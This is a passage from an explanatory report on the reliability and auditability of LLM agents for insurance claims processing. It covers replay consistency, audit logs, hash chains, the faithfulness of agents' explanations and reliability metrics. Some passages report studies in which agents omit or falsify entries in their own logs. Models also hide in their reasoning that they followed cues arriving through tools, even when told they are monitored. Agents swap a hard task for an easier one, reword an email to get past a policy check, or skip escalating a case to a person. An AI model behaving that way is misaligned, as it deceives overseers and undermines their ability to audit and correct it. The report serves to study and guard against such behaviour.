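Three runs with no repetition would score 33%, the lowest possible figure, so Sonnet's 45.0% is not far above the minimum. Even when all three runs reached the same decision, their full paths differed about two-thirds of the time (66.7% for Terra and 68.9% for Sonnet).

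Part of the gap between decision agreement and path agreement comes from how agreement is measured. Each task has only three possible decisions but a practically unlimited number of paths, so decisions will nearly always agree more often. The cases were also synthetic, and no independent expert checked the answers treated as correct. Path agreement is reliable only if the logs are complete, since it stayed perfect when Khatchadourian deleted the same calls from every run's log.

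Data error DQ-003 shows what the measure in the third row of the table detects. A record lacked its CUSIP, the code that identifies an American security. In all three runs, Sonnet fetched the error details, looked up reference data, searched the history of earlier fixes, called the tool that passes a case to a person, and returned "escalate". The three runs are identical on the first two measures.

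All three runs escalated the case, but their history searches differed. In the first run, Sonnet searched for "missing cusip ticker corporate_actions" and found nothing. In the other two, it searched for "missing_cusip_ticker_lookup" and found an entry about 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. Sonnet also worded its reason for the person receiving the case differently in each run, so path agreement was 1/3 instead of 2/3. Exact comparison gives a reworded sentence as much weight as a search that missed the evidence, so an insurer that copies the method should score free-text arguments separately.

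Averages can also hide changes, which is why step 5 of the protocol matters. In older runs of Qwen 2.5 7B, only the path changed in one case and only the decision changed in another. The two cases offset each other, so decision agreement and path agreement were both 99.625%, as they would be if decisions and paths always changed together.

Agents can repeat themselves exactly when the task leaves them little choice. In a separate check, two small local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, did 50 reconciliation cases eight times each, and every case required the same four look-ups. Excluding one Qwen case that had formatting failures, the decision, path and final text were the same in all eight runs of each case. An insurer whose cases all need the same four look-ups could write a script instead.

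### Partial similarity and identical text

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports figures that look much better. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs, using simulated tools such as email, contacts and calendars. A typical task was to find Alice's address and email her that a meeting had moved. The tools returned fixed answers, and the temperature was 1.0. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

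Yagubyan measured similarity between pairs of runs, which gives partial credit. For tool order, the score counts the insertions, deletions or swaps needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. For arguments, it divides the number of values both runs used at each step by the number that either used. The averages were 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. Two five-step paths that differ in one call score 0.8 for order, whereas path agreement counts them as different. So 0.87 here and 69.4% in DFAH-Bench could describe much the same behaviour.

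Vague requests made the arguments less consistent. The argument score was 0.52 on tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 on well-specified tasks, a larger gap than the difference between models. An insurer that wants more consistent runs should probably make its instructions more specific before it changes its model.

Yagubyan also recommends checking only the first two tool calls of each run, because 60% of divergences began there. That figure supports the advice less than it seems to, because easy tasks averaged about two calls and hard ones about three, so most calls in the study were first or second calls.

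For the insurer, the study's most useful finding is that steadier tool order went with fewer errors. When a model's tool order was steady on a task (a score of at least 0.90), 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less steady. Variation in arguments had no detectable link with errors. But the study compared combinations of model and task, and a hard task may cause both unsteady tool order and mistakes. The result doesn't establish that, among ten runs on one claim, the run with an unusual tool order is more likely to be wrong.

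Khatchadourian and Franco's 2025 drift study used a stricter test, which required repeated runs to produce identical text. Five models did three financial tasks at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, with 16 runs of each combination, or 480 in total. The tasks were answering questions using American banks' annual reports, writing short client summaries in a fixed format, and turning plain-English questions into SQL database queries. Khatchadourian and Franco kept the inputs constant by fixing the order in which the search tool returned passages from the reports.

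At temperature zero, two small models (Qwen2.5 7B and Granite 3 8B) produced the same text in all 16 runs of every task, while the output of GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, matched in only two of 16 (12.5%). At a temperature of 0.2, the four models other than GPT-OSS-120B still wrote identical SQL every time, but their answers about the annual reports matched in only 25% to 87.5% of runs. Steps that output a query or a policy number are therefore likely to be more repeatable than steps that output a paragraph.

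The way a provider serves a very large model is a likelier explanation for its nondeterminism than its size. Qwen3-235B is about twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B, and it gave 1,000 identical answers once Thinking Machines Lab had replaced the kernels. This evidence doesn't support Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusion that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work because nondeterminism in very large ones is "an emergent property of model architecture". A firm that followed their advice would give up a lot of accuracy for identical wording that it may not need.

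### Whether a changed path matters when the decision holds

Some variation is harmless, such as making two independent look-ups in a different order. In the July replays, Sonnet's agreement was 45.0% on full paths but 56.9% on the returned results alone, so some of its changed arguments brought back the same information. Yagubyan's result on arguments and errors is consistent with this.

Other variation is harder to dismiss. In DQ-003 the evidence behind the decision changed, and in a less clear-cut case the decision might have changed too. The actions an agent takes along the way can also vary. In DQ-001, from Khatchadourian's earlier study, a trade had a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4 chose to quarantine the record in all three runs, so decision agreement was perfect, but it called the tool that alerts a person only in the first. In a live process, that difference would determine whether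 anyone heard about the problem.

Khatchadourian treats the gap between decision agreement and path agreement as a reason to inspect a case, not as a measure of harm, which seems right. The insurer can ignore differences in the order of independent look-ups. A person should read the cases where runs retrieved different evidence or one run opened records that another did not. Any difference in calls that make payments, send notices or change records should count as a failed test, even if the decision is the same.

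Human clerks vary too. Two claims handlers given the same exception will open screens in different orders, and one may phone the garage while the other searches by number plate. Insurers accept this variation, but they check the decision and the note on the file, and they limit how much a handler can pay without approval.

The strength of this reply depends on who or what does the step now. In the routine part of the windscreen process, an agent would replace a bot that takes the same path every time, and the firm's controls may rely on that, so the agent should be compared with the bot rather than with a clerk. In the exception queue, a handler does the searching now, so the comparison with a person is fair and the reply is strong.

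The insurer could also test its handlers' consistency by giving several of them the same 50 old exceptions, without telling them the outcomes, and calculating their decision agreement in the same way as the agent's. Khatchadourian and Yagubyan tested only models, so their figures don't show whether an agent that agrees with itself 95% of the time is more consistent than a team of handlers, though it may well be.

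Repeated runs can also serve as a check in the live process. Khatchadourian and Franco suggest running the model several times on high-stakes cases and going ahead only if the outputs agree. For the insurer's 300 exceptions, three runs each would raise the agent's monthly bill from $56 to $168, and the handler would see a suggestion only when all three runs named the same policy. This catches cases where the agent's answer varies between runs, but not mistakes that all three runs share, such as picking another customer with the same name because that record comes first in the search results.

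## Keeping a record that an auditor can use

Replays show how an agent tends to behave, but a complaint or an audit usually concerns one run from months ago. The auditor has to work from whatever records remain of that run.

Suppose a customer complains in March that the insurer charged somebody else's windscreen claim to their policy in November. If the scripted bot handled the claim, an auditor can work out what happened from the log and that day's script, because the script chooses a policy only by matching the number on the invoice. Rerunning the script on November's data would confirm the explanation.

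If an agent handled the claim, the log might show that it searched by name, found two customers called J. Smith and chose the first, but not why. The agent may choose the second on a rerun, and even if it chooses the first again, that only shows that it tends to make this choice.

An agent's record can show what the agent did, on what evidence and under whose authority about as well as a bot's can, if the firm designs it to. It is harder to establish why the model chose one step over another.

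### What to write down

FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, suggests in FINRA's *GenAI* guidance for 2026 that firms may want to store prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. That would do for a chatbot. For an agent, the record needs more:

- the case, with a separate number for each attempt
- the model requested and the model name returned
- the versions of the instruction, the tool descriptions and the fixed checks
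- the settings in the request that the software really sent
- every tool call in order, with its arguments and full result
- errors, retries and blocked requests, each linked to the call it followed
- the model's final text, and separately the decision that the software read from it
- each check that ran and its result
- who approved the outcome, when, and exactly what they approved

The final text and the decision need separate entries so that an auditor can check whether the decision came from the text. In the records behind *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian found that when the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's text, it filled in the last option on the list, such as "quarantine", and the log didn't mark the substitution. Some of the recorded decisions may therefore not have come from the model.

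A log that leaves out blocked requests can make a bad run look clean. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewords the email and gets a person's approval. If the log shows only the last attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or a way round the policy. The paper also proves that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log holds. If the windscreen log lists payments without their amounts, an auditor can't use it to check whether the $1,000 limit held.

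Here is what the record might look like for an exception in which the garage typed the letter O for a zero.

| Entry | Content | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Claim 5203, attempt 1, 12 November | Agent's software |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 5.5 requested, same name returned | Agent's software |
| Versions | Instruction 12, tool descriptions 7, checks 3 | Agent's software |
| Settings sent | At most 12 steps, no temperature | Agent's software |
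| 09:14:03 | Read invoice: $410, policy 7O418, plate KR62 TVD, repaired 3 November | Agent's software, document store |
| 09:14:06 | Search policy "7O418": no match | Agent's software, policy system |
| 09:14:09 | Search plate "KR62 TVD": error, timed out | Agent's software |
| 09:14:15 | Retry of the plate search: one match, policy 70418 | Agent's software, policy system |
| 09:14:18 | Look up cover, policy 70418, 3 November: active, glass included | Agent's software, policy system |
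| 09:14:22 | Suggestion: policy 70418, pay $410. Stated reason: plate matches, number differs by one character | Agent's software |
| 09:14:22 | Checks: policy exists, total within limit, no earlier payment. All passed | Checking code |
| 10:31:40 | Handler 27 approves claim 5203, policy 70418, $410, garage's account | Approval system |
| 10:31:44 | Payment of $410 made, with reference | Payment system |

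### Why the agent's own log is not enough

The right-hand column matters because software that writes a log can leave things out of it. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tested how easily a firm would notice such omissions. Two small local models, Qwen 3.5 and Granite 4.1 3B, each worked through eight invented reconciliation cases three times, which gave 48 runs. Half the cases required three look-ups, and the other half supplied all the figures in the prompt, so look-ups were optional. Khatchadourian then made two altered copies of each log, one without its first tool call and one without any calls, and tried several ways of detecting the missing calls.

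| Check | Altered logs caught, first call deleted | Altered logs caught, all calls deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and path agreement across repeats | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Required tool names present | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| Comparison with a record made as each tool finished | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Agreement between repeats stayed perfect because the same calls were missing from every one. The check for required tool names caught only the runs where the look-ups were compulsory. A complete second copy predictably exposes deletions, and Khatchadourian says that ordinary comparison detects them, so the useful result is how badly the simpler checks did.

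Both records in that test came from the same running program, so a fault that affected the whole program might not have appeared in either. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept their second record outside the agent's software. It included all traffic to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They compared this record with the agent's own log, using rules fixed beforehand, and detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean logs. They tested coding agents on tasks of seven minutes or less, so the figures may not apply to office work.

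The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection happened in 19 of 28 runs, and each log looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks, the ready-made software that firms build agents on, and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

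The insurer already has most of a second source because its policy and payment systems keep their own logs, though it may need to turn on logging of look-ups as well as changes. A short program can then compare these logs with the agent's log every night. A look-up that appears only in the policy system's log was omitted from the agent's log, and one that appears only in the agent's log may never have happened. The matching needs some tolerance because a search that timed out, like the one retried in the sample record, may or may not have reached the policy system.

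The same approach can show whether the firm's statements about its agent, such as "a handler approves every payment", are true. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a statement until the firm specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the statement is true. The insurer might state that, for every exception it paid in November, the approval system holds an approval that names the claim, policy, amount and account and that a signed-in handler gave before the payment.

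To prove that every payment was approved, the insurer has to match each one to an entry in the approval log. A single payment without an approval disproves the claim, as long as the log is complete. If the insurer has lost an hour of the log, nobody can tell whether the payments in that hour were approved.

Zhao also distinguishes an approval from a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. In an invented example, the agent's software logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions holds no permission for that recipient and attachment. The email breaks the firm's policy because the log shows only that an interface recorded a confirmation. Even a proper approval doesn't show whether handler 27 looked at the invoice before pressing the button.

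### Protecting the log and the people in it

A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the hash. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple design in which each log entry includes a hash of its own content combined with the previous entry's hash. If someone edits or deletes an entry, the later hashes no longer match, and a checking program reports the first mismatch.

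Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recompute every hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore has the operator copy the latest hash to storage that nobody can overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's own systems. The insurer could send each day's last hash to its external auditor.

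Hash chains are worth having and add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action beforehand and recording it in tamper-evident form, which is negligible next to the seconds an agent spends waiting for its model. But a chain only protects what the software wrote, whether or not it is accurate. Dai and colleagues made a coding agent falsify its log as it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others, and the hash chain passed verification in all 28.

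A full record also creates a privacy problem, because an agent that opens a customer's earlier claims copies them into the log whether or not it needed them. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) describes a complete transcript as unnecessary and sometimes unsafe, and proposes storing categories, reason codes and hashes instead. However, a hash can show that a search result changed but not what it contained, and an auditor looking into the J. Smith claim would need to see both customer records.

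*aiAuthZ* describes a way to keep the detail for a limited time. It encrypts the personal data and computes the chain from hashes of the data and the decisions, not from the encrypted data, so the chain can still be verified after the system erases the data at the end of the retention period. Each hash should include a random value that the insurer erases along with the data, because there are few enough number plates that someone could otherwise hash every possible one and look for a match. How long the insurer must keep the detail depends on the rules it operates under.

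### Whether the model's explanation counts as evidence

One way to find out why the agent chose a policy is to ask it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the software can require a stated reason with each suggestion, as in the sample record. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that a model's written reasoning can't serve as an explanation unless it is separately verified. In one experiment they review, researchers planted an answer in the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

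A newer study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), is closer to an agent's situation. It gave 15 open models questions whose answers could be slanted, along with clues about the user's preferences, such as their politics. The same clue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's result. When the clue came through a tool, all 15 models were less likely to write in their reasoning that they had decided to follow the preference. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

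The windscreen agent learns about a claim only through tools. A note on a customer's file such as "complains a lot, settle quickly" could influence its suggestion without appearing in its reasoning. The risk is probably smaller than on Gema's questions, because matching a policy number requires less judgment, but the study didn't include office tasks.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do on a similar case. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make and explain decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation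 delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions of a model's behavior are right 80% of the time without its explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 20%, because a fifth of the errors are gone. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, so the explanations carried information. But 5% to 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2's explanation for letting a car continue into four men was that it avoided taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes of the two groups at risk were swapped.

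Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than other models' explanations did, and inferred that models have some private knowledge of themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such knowledge. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, and for each model, the other's predictions were as accurate as its own. The experiments differ too much to settle the matter, but whichever is right, the insurer needs to check explanations that mislead even 5% of the time.

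So the record should include the agent's stated reason as a claim to test. If the agent writes that it checked the cover, the log should contain a cover look-up. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes automating this check by comparing the calls an agent reports with those that separate software intercepted.

A stated cause needs to be tested by experiment, and Karvonen and colleagues show how to do this. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers replaced the names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", it misread the code in only one of 30, which showed that the names had misled it. Tools that read the model's internal activity did not help predict the results of such experiments. A full investigation cost $1 to $2. For the J. Smith complaint, the insurer could swap the order of the two customers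 in a copy of the search results, run the agent 30 times on each version, and check whether it always picks the customer listed first.

Such an experiment only works while the provider still offers that model. The insurer also can't rely on asking for a reason later, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, explanations can vary between runs on the same input. An explanation written in March is new text, so the insurer should keep the one the agent gave in November.

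An agent's explanation can also sway whoever checks its decision. In a simulated bank, Khatchadourian had a model judge whether a referral offer could go ahead after its expiry date. The model approved 18 of 20 requests when it could see the agent's reasoning and one of 20 when it couldn't. The result comes from one selected task, removing the reasoning also shortened the input, and a different judge blocked every expired offer with or without the reasoning. Still, the insurer's approval screen should probably show the invoice and the policy record above the agent's reasoning.

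### Who reads the logs

Reading a run like the one for claim 5203 might take a person five minutes. At 300 exceptions a month, that is 25 hours, as much time as handlers spent on the exceptions before the insurer had an agent. If the agent took over all 10,000 claims, reading the runs would take more than 800 hours.

Models read logs faster than people do, but they share some of the same weaknesses. Dai and colleagues gave logs to three models and a panel of volunteers. The models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they were much worse at detecting altered logs. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of altered logs and 5% of clean ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% and 42%. The volunteers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of altered logs and 10% of clean ones. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of the evidence they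 cited rested on anything beyond the agent's own words.

The nightly matching program should cover every run, and people should read the mismatches, the disputed claims and a sample of the rest. Matching can't detect a claim filed under the wrong J. Smith, because the agent's log, the policy system and the payment system all recorded the same wrong policy. Someone has to compare the invoice with the customer's record to find that error, so the insurer should pick part of the sample at random. Reviewers should open the invoice before they read the agent's reasoning.

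## Estimating how and how often each kind of system fails

The number of runs reviewers need to read depends on how the system fails. A bot's errors mostly come from a few causes in its script or its surroundings, so finding one error often reveals a whole group with the same cause. But an agent can get a claim right one day and get the same claim wrong the next.

### How bots fail

Claims a bot couldn't finish are easy to count because they are in the exception queue. A script that keeps running with a wrong rule is more dangerous.

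Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, that applied a wrong rule to look for people who had been overpaid social security benefits. As the Federal Court of Australia explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

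Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The system would average the income over the year's 26 fortnights and calculate that this person had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and owed money back.

Many people on benefits have irregular work, so the averaging rule failed for many of the people it covered. The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It later admitted that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the official inquiry's finding that one phase of the scheme had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

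One test on a casual worker's records would have exposed the error, and the court wrote that the problem should have been obvious to senior officials. Because the rule treated every case the same way, the government could work out which debts came from averaging alone, and it promised to withdraw them all and refund the money. The scheme has still cost it more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Refunds came too late for some people. One mother told the court that her son had taken his own life after a demand for a debt that she said he didn't owe.

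For the windscreen insurer, the equivalent would be a developer typing the limit as $10,000 instead of $1,000. A single test invoice for $1,001 exposes the mistake, because the bot pays it every time. After correcting the script, the insurer can search for payments over $1,000 that no handler approved and rerun those claims under the right limit. If the limit is only a sentence in an agent's instructions, and the agent fails to apply it to 1% of large invoices, the same test has a 99% chance of missing the fault.

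Script failures can also be expensive. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss to a technician who had copied new trading code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. Knight had also moved the step that counted completed purchases and sales without retesting the old function, so the eighth server kept sending orders that had already been filled, turning 212 customer orders into millions.

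Testing the other seven servers would have found nothing wrong, and a rerun could not have undone the four million trades. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The insurer should therefore run its test invoices on every machine that runs the bot after every release, and assign someone to read the error messages.

### How agents fail

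Agents sometimes crash too, but their more serious failures look like finished work. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, found that the mix of errors changes as models improve. Among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreading the task or poor professional judgment accounted for 85% of the attempts with wrong results, and faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet accounted for 13%. For eight weaker agents, the shares were 52% and 47%.

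Some agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month, and some used simple interest where the task called for a Canadian compound method. The resulting spreadsheets raised no error, and their totals looked plausible. The stronger agents got fewer tasks wrong, but a larger share of their remaining errors were silent.

An agent can also fail to involve a person, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in two of Khatchadourian's three runs on the trade with a negative price. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) classes late escalation, choosing the wrong tool, skipping validation and retrying without limit as failures of the agent's working loop, which can occur even when each output looks plausible.

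Sometimes an agent replaces a difficult task with an easier one. One spreadsheet task in *MBABench-2.0* required a daily model, and an agent running on Kimi K3 built a monthly approximation instead. Similarly, if the windscreen agent can't find cover under the policy on the invoice, it might suggest a second policy the customer holds that includes glass.

### Errors over many steps

If each step of a 20-step task succeeds 99% of the time and any failed step spoils the result, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). An agent that handled routine windscreen claims in five such steps would get 95% right, leaving about 490 wrong claims a month. To finish 99% of 20-step tasks correctly, an agent would need a 99.95% success rate at each step, or one failure in 2,000 steps.

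The calculation assumes that nothing later in the run corrects a mistake. If checks caught and corrected nine in ten errors as they happened, the 20-step task would succeed 98% of the time. The insurer also has to measure how often a step succeeds in runs where every earlier step succeeded. If it counts all runs, one early mistake can show up as several failed steps, and the estimate for the whole task will be too low.

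Research on long tasks supports the same conclusion. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) cites evaluations in which reliable completion dropped sharply as tasks grew longer. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated start-up for a year, three times each, over hundreds of turns. The models managed staff and chose contracts while some clients acted against the firm's interests. Failure to detect those clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies. The best predictor of success was how much a model used its scratchpad, the only place it could keep information after older text dropped out of the prompt.

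Bookkeeping errors build up in a similar way, because one month's closing balance is the next month's opening balance. Penrose Labs tested this in 2025 with AccountingBench, which used a year of data from a real software company. According to the accounting firm GMA CPA, Penrose compared how the models and a human accountant closed the books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes the outcome as a failure for AI, though the models tested are now more than a year old.

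*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested nine newer models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model passed more than 21.5% of the tasks even once in eight attempts, or more than 2.6% (about four tasks) on all eight. A firm that saw only the 56.4% average would not guess how few tasks even the most consistent model could do reliably. Both pass rates would be far higher on windscreen claims, which are much simpler.

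### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the insurer lets an agent handle all 10,000 claims, and reviewers check 300 of them at random and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, or about 5% when *p* is 1%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the sample can't rule out an error rate of just under 1%, or about 100 wrong claims a month. At $640 each, those errors would cost about $64,000.

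Dividing three by the number of clean cases quickly gives the same answer. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or ten wrong claims a month, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 claims without finding an error. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours instead of 25.

An imperfect agent can easily pass the smaller test. If it gets 0.2% of claims wrong, or 20 a month, a sample of 300 will contain no errors 55% of the time. Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only half and find none in a sample of 300, the error rate could still be as high as about 2%.

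Random sampling is weakest on unusual claims. Suppose 1% of claims involve two customers with the same name, and the agent picks the wrong one half the time. That makes 50 wrong claims a month, but a random sample of 300 would contain only about three claims of this kind, and 22% of the time it would include none of the wrong ones. Reviewers should take extra claims from the groups most likely to cause trouble, such as shared names and new garages, and then weight each group by its true share of the 10,000 when they calculate the overall error rate.

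This arithmetic treats each claim as a separate trial, which suits an agent. But a bot gives the same result on every invoice with the same layout and conditions, so 100 such invoices count as one test. A bot's test cases should cover every layout and every branch of the script, including totals just above and below $1,000.

Test results also become outdated when the system changes. Pan and colleagues advise documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects. An insurer that rewrites the agent's instruction every month therefore can't pool results from different months to get a larger sample.

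### Twelve measures of reliability

An error rate doesn't show whether the errors fall on the same claims each time, how serious they are, or whether anything gives warning of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., ICML 2026) measures these separately. It takes four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics, each running from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

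Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They used 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, after other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Each agent did every task five times. In further rounds, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or made a fifth of the tool calls fail.

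Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest among the 15 agents.

| Property | Metric | What it would measure for the windscreen agent | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs on a claim all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Choice of actions | Whether runs use the same mix of tools | 0.77–0.90 |
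| | Order of actions | Whether runs use them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Whether time and cost stay steady | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when a policy search times out | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Success when the policy system changes its date format | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Wording | Success when someone rephrases the instruction | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% of the claims it rates 80% certain are right | 0.36–0.93 |
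| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident on claims it gets right | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | How close each stated confidence is to the actual result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of claims handled without breaking a rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | How mild the damage is when it does break one | 0.39–0.88 |

The agents' accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

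That conclusion needs some care because the overall score hides several effects. Outcome consistency for one task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails all five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on this metric, higher than ten of the other 14 agents, largely because it failed so consistently. Robustness was already close to its maximum for most agents, so it had little room to improve.

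The six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable, so capability helps. But more than three-quarters of the gap between the top and bottom agents' overall scores comes from predictability, which counts toward those scores only through the Brier score. The Brier score rises with accuracy even if an agent can't tell which tasks it got wrong. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.33 if it were right on 17% of tasks and 0.83 if it were right on 80%. The insurer will learn more from the separate metrics than from the overall score.

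Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. On τ-bench, recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, the error an insurer cares about most. A language model judged the violations, so some of the judgments may be wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy alone makes an agent reliable only when that accuracy is perfect. Two agents could each get 95% of claims right, with one always failing on handwritten invoices and the other failing on a different 5% every day. The insurer could send handwritten invoices to a person, but it has no similarly simple way to catch the second agent's errors.

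### Results on newer models

The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Tests of later models partly overlap with the tracker's and show that the leading models differ in consistency as well as skill.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents engineering tasks in unfamiliar software, with five runs per task. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A firm that can check several attempts would therefore do better with Opus 5.5, while an insurer that needs the first attempt to be right would prefer Astra, if the pattern carried over from coding to claims processing.

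Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest average of all the models, moving by only 0.4 points between rounds. Its results on individual tasks varied the most, but the gains and losses cancelled out across the whole test. An insurer that tracked only the agent's monthly accuracy could miss the same kind of variation.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared clean tasks with versions that contained added hazards, across 16 models and more than 200,000 runs. The five strongest models fell from 92.9% on the clean tasks to 46.3% on the hazardous ones, nearly twice the drop of the five weakest. The ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra moving from fifth on the clean tasks to first on the hazardous ones.

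Repeated attempts helped little. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks on one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones even when allowed four attempts. All 13 models that ran four times failed more tasks on every attempt than on only some attempts. If the insurer replayed a claim several times to measure consistency, these models would repeat many of their wrong answers. The test set therefore needs hazardous cases, such as ones with duplicate customers or half-finished earlier runs.

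### Whether confidence scores can pick the cases to refer

An insurer might ask the agent how sure it is of each claim and send the least certain ones to a handler. This works only if the agent is less confident on the claims it gets wrong, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. An agent that reports 95% confidence on every claim and gets 95% right is perfectly calibrated, but the insurer can't use its scores to choose which claims to refer.

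Calibration has improved a good deal in recent models, especially Claude. On Princeton's tracker, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from about 7 percentage points in the best case to 64 in the worst.

Discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, has improved less. Random ratings would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate agent was one of the two that scored 0.54.

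The results were worse on τ-bench, which resembles claims work more closely than GAIA does. Every agent was badly overconfident, and most models' most confident answers were no more accurate than a random selection of their answers. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. The same team called predictability the weakest of the four properties in AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version of the research.

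The researchers got these ratings simply by asking the agent for a number from 0 to 100 after each task. A separate judge model, or a predictor the insurer trained on its own past claims, might do better but would cost more.

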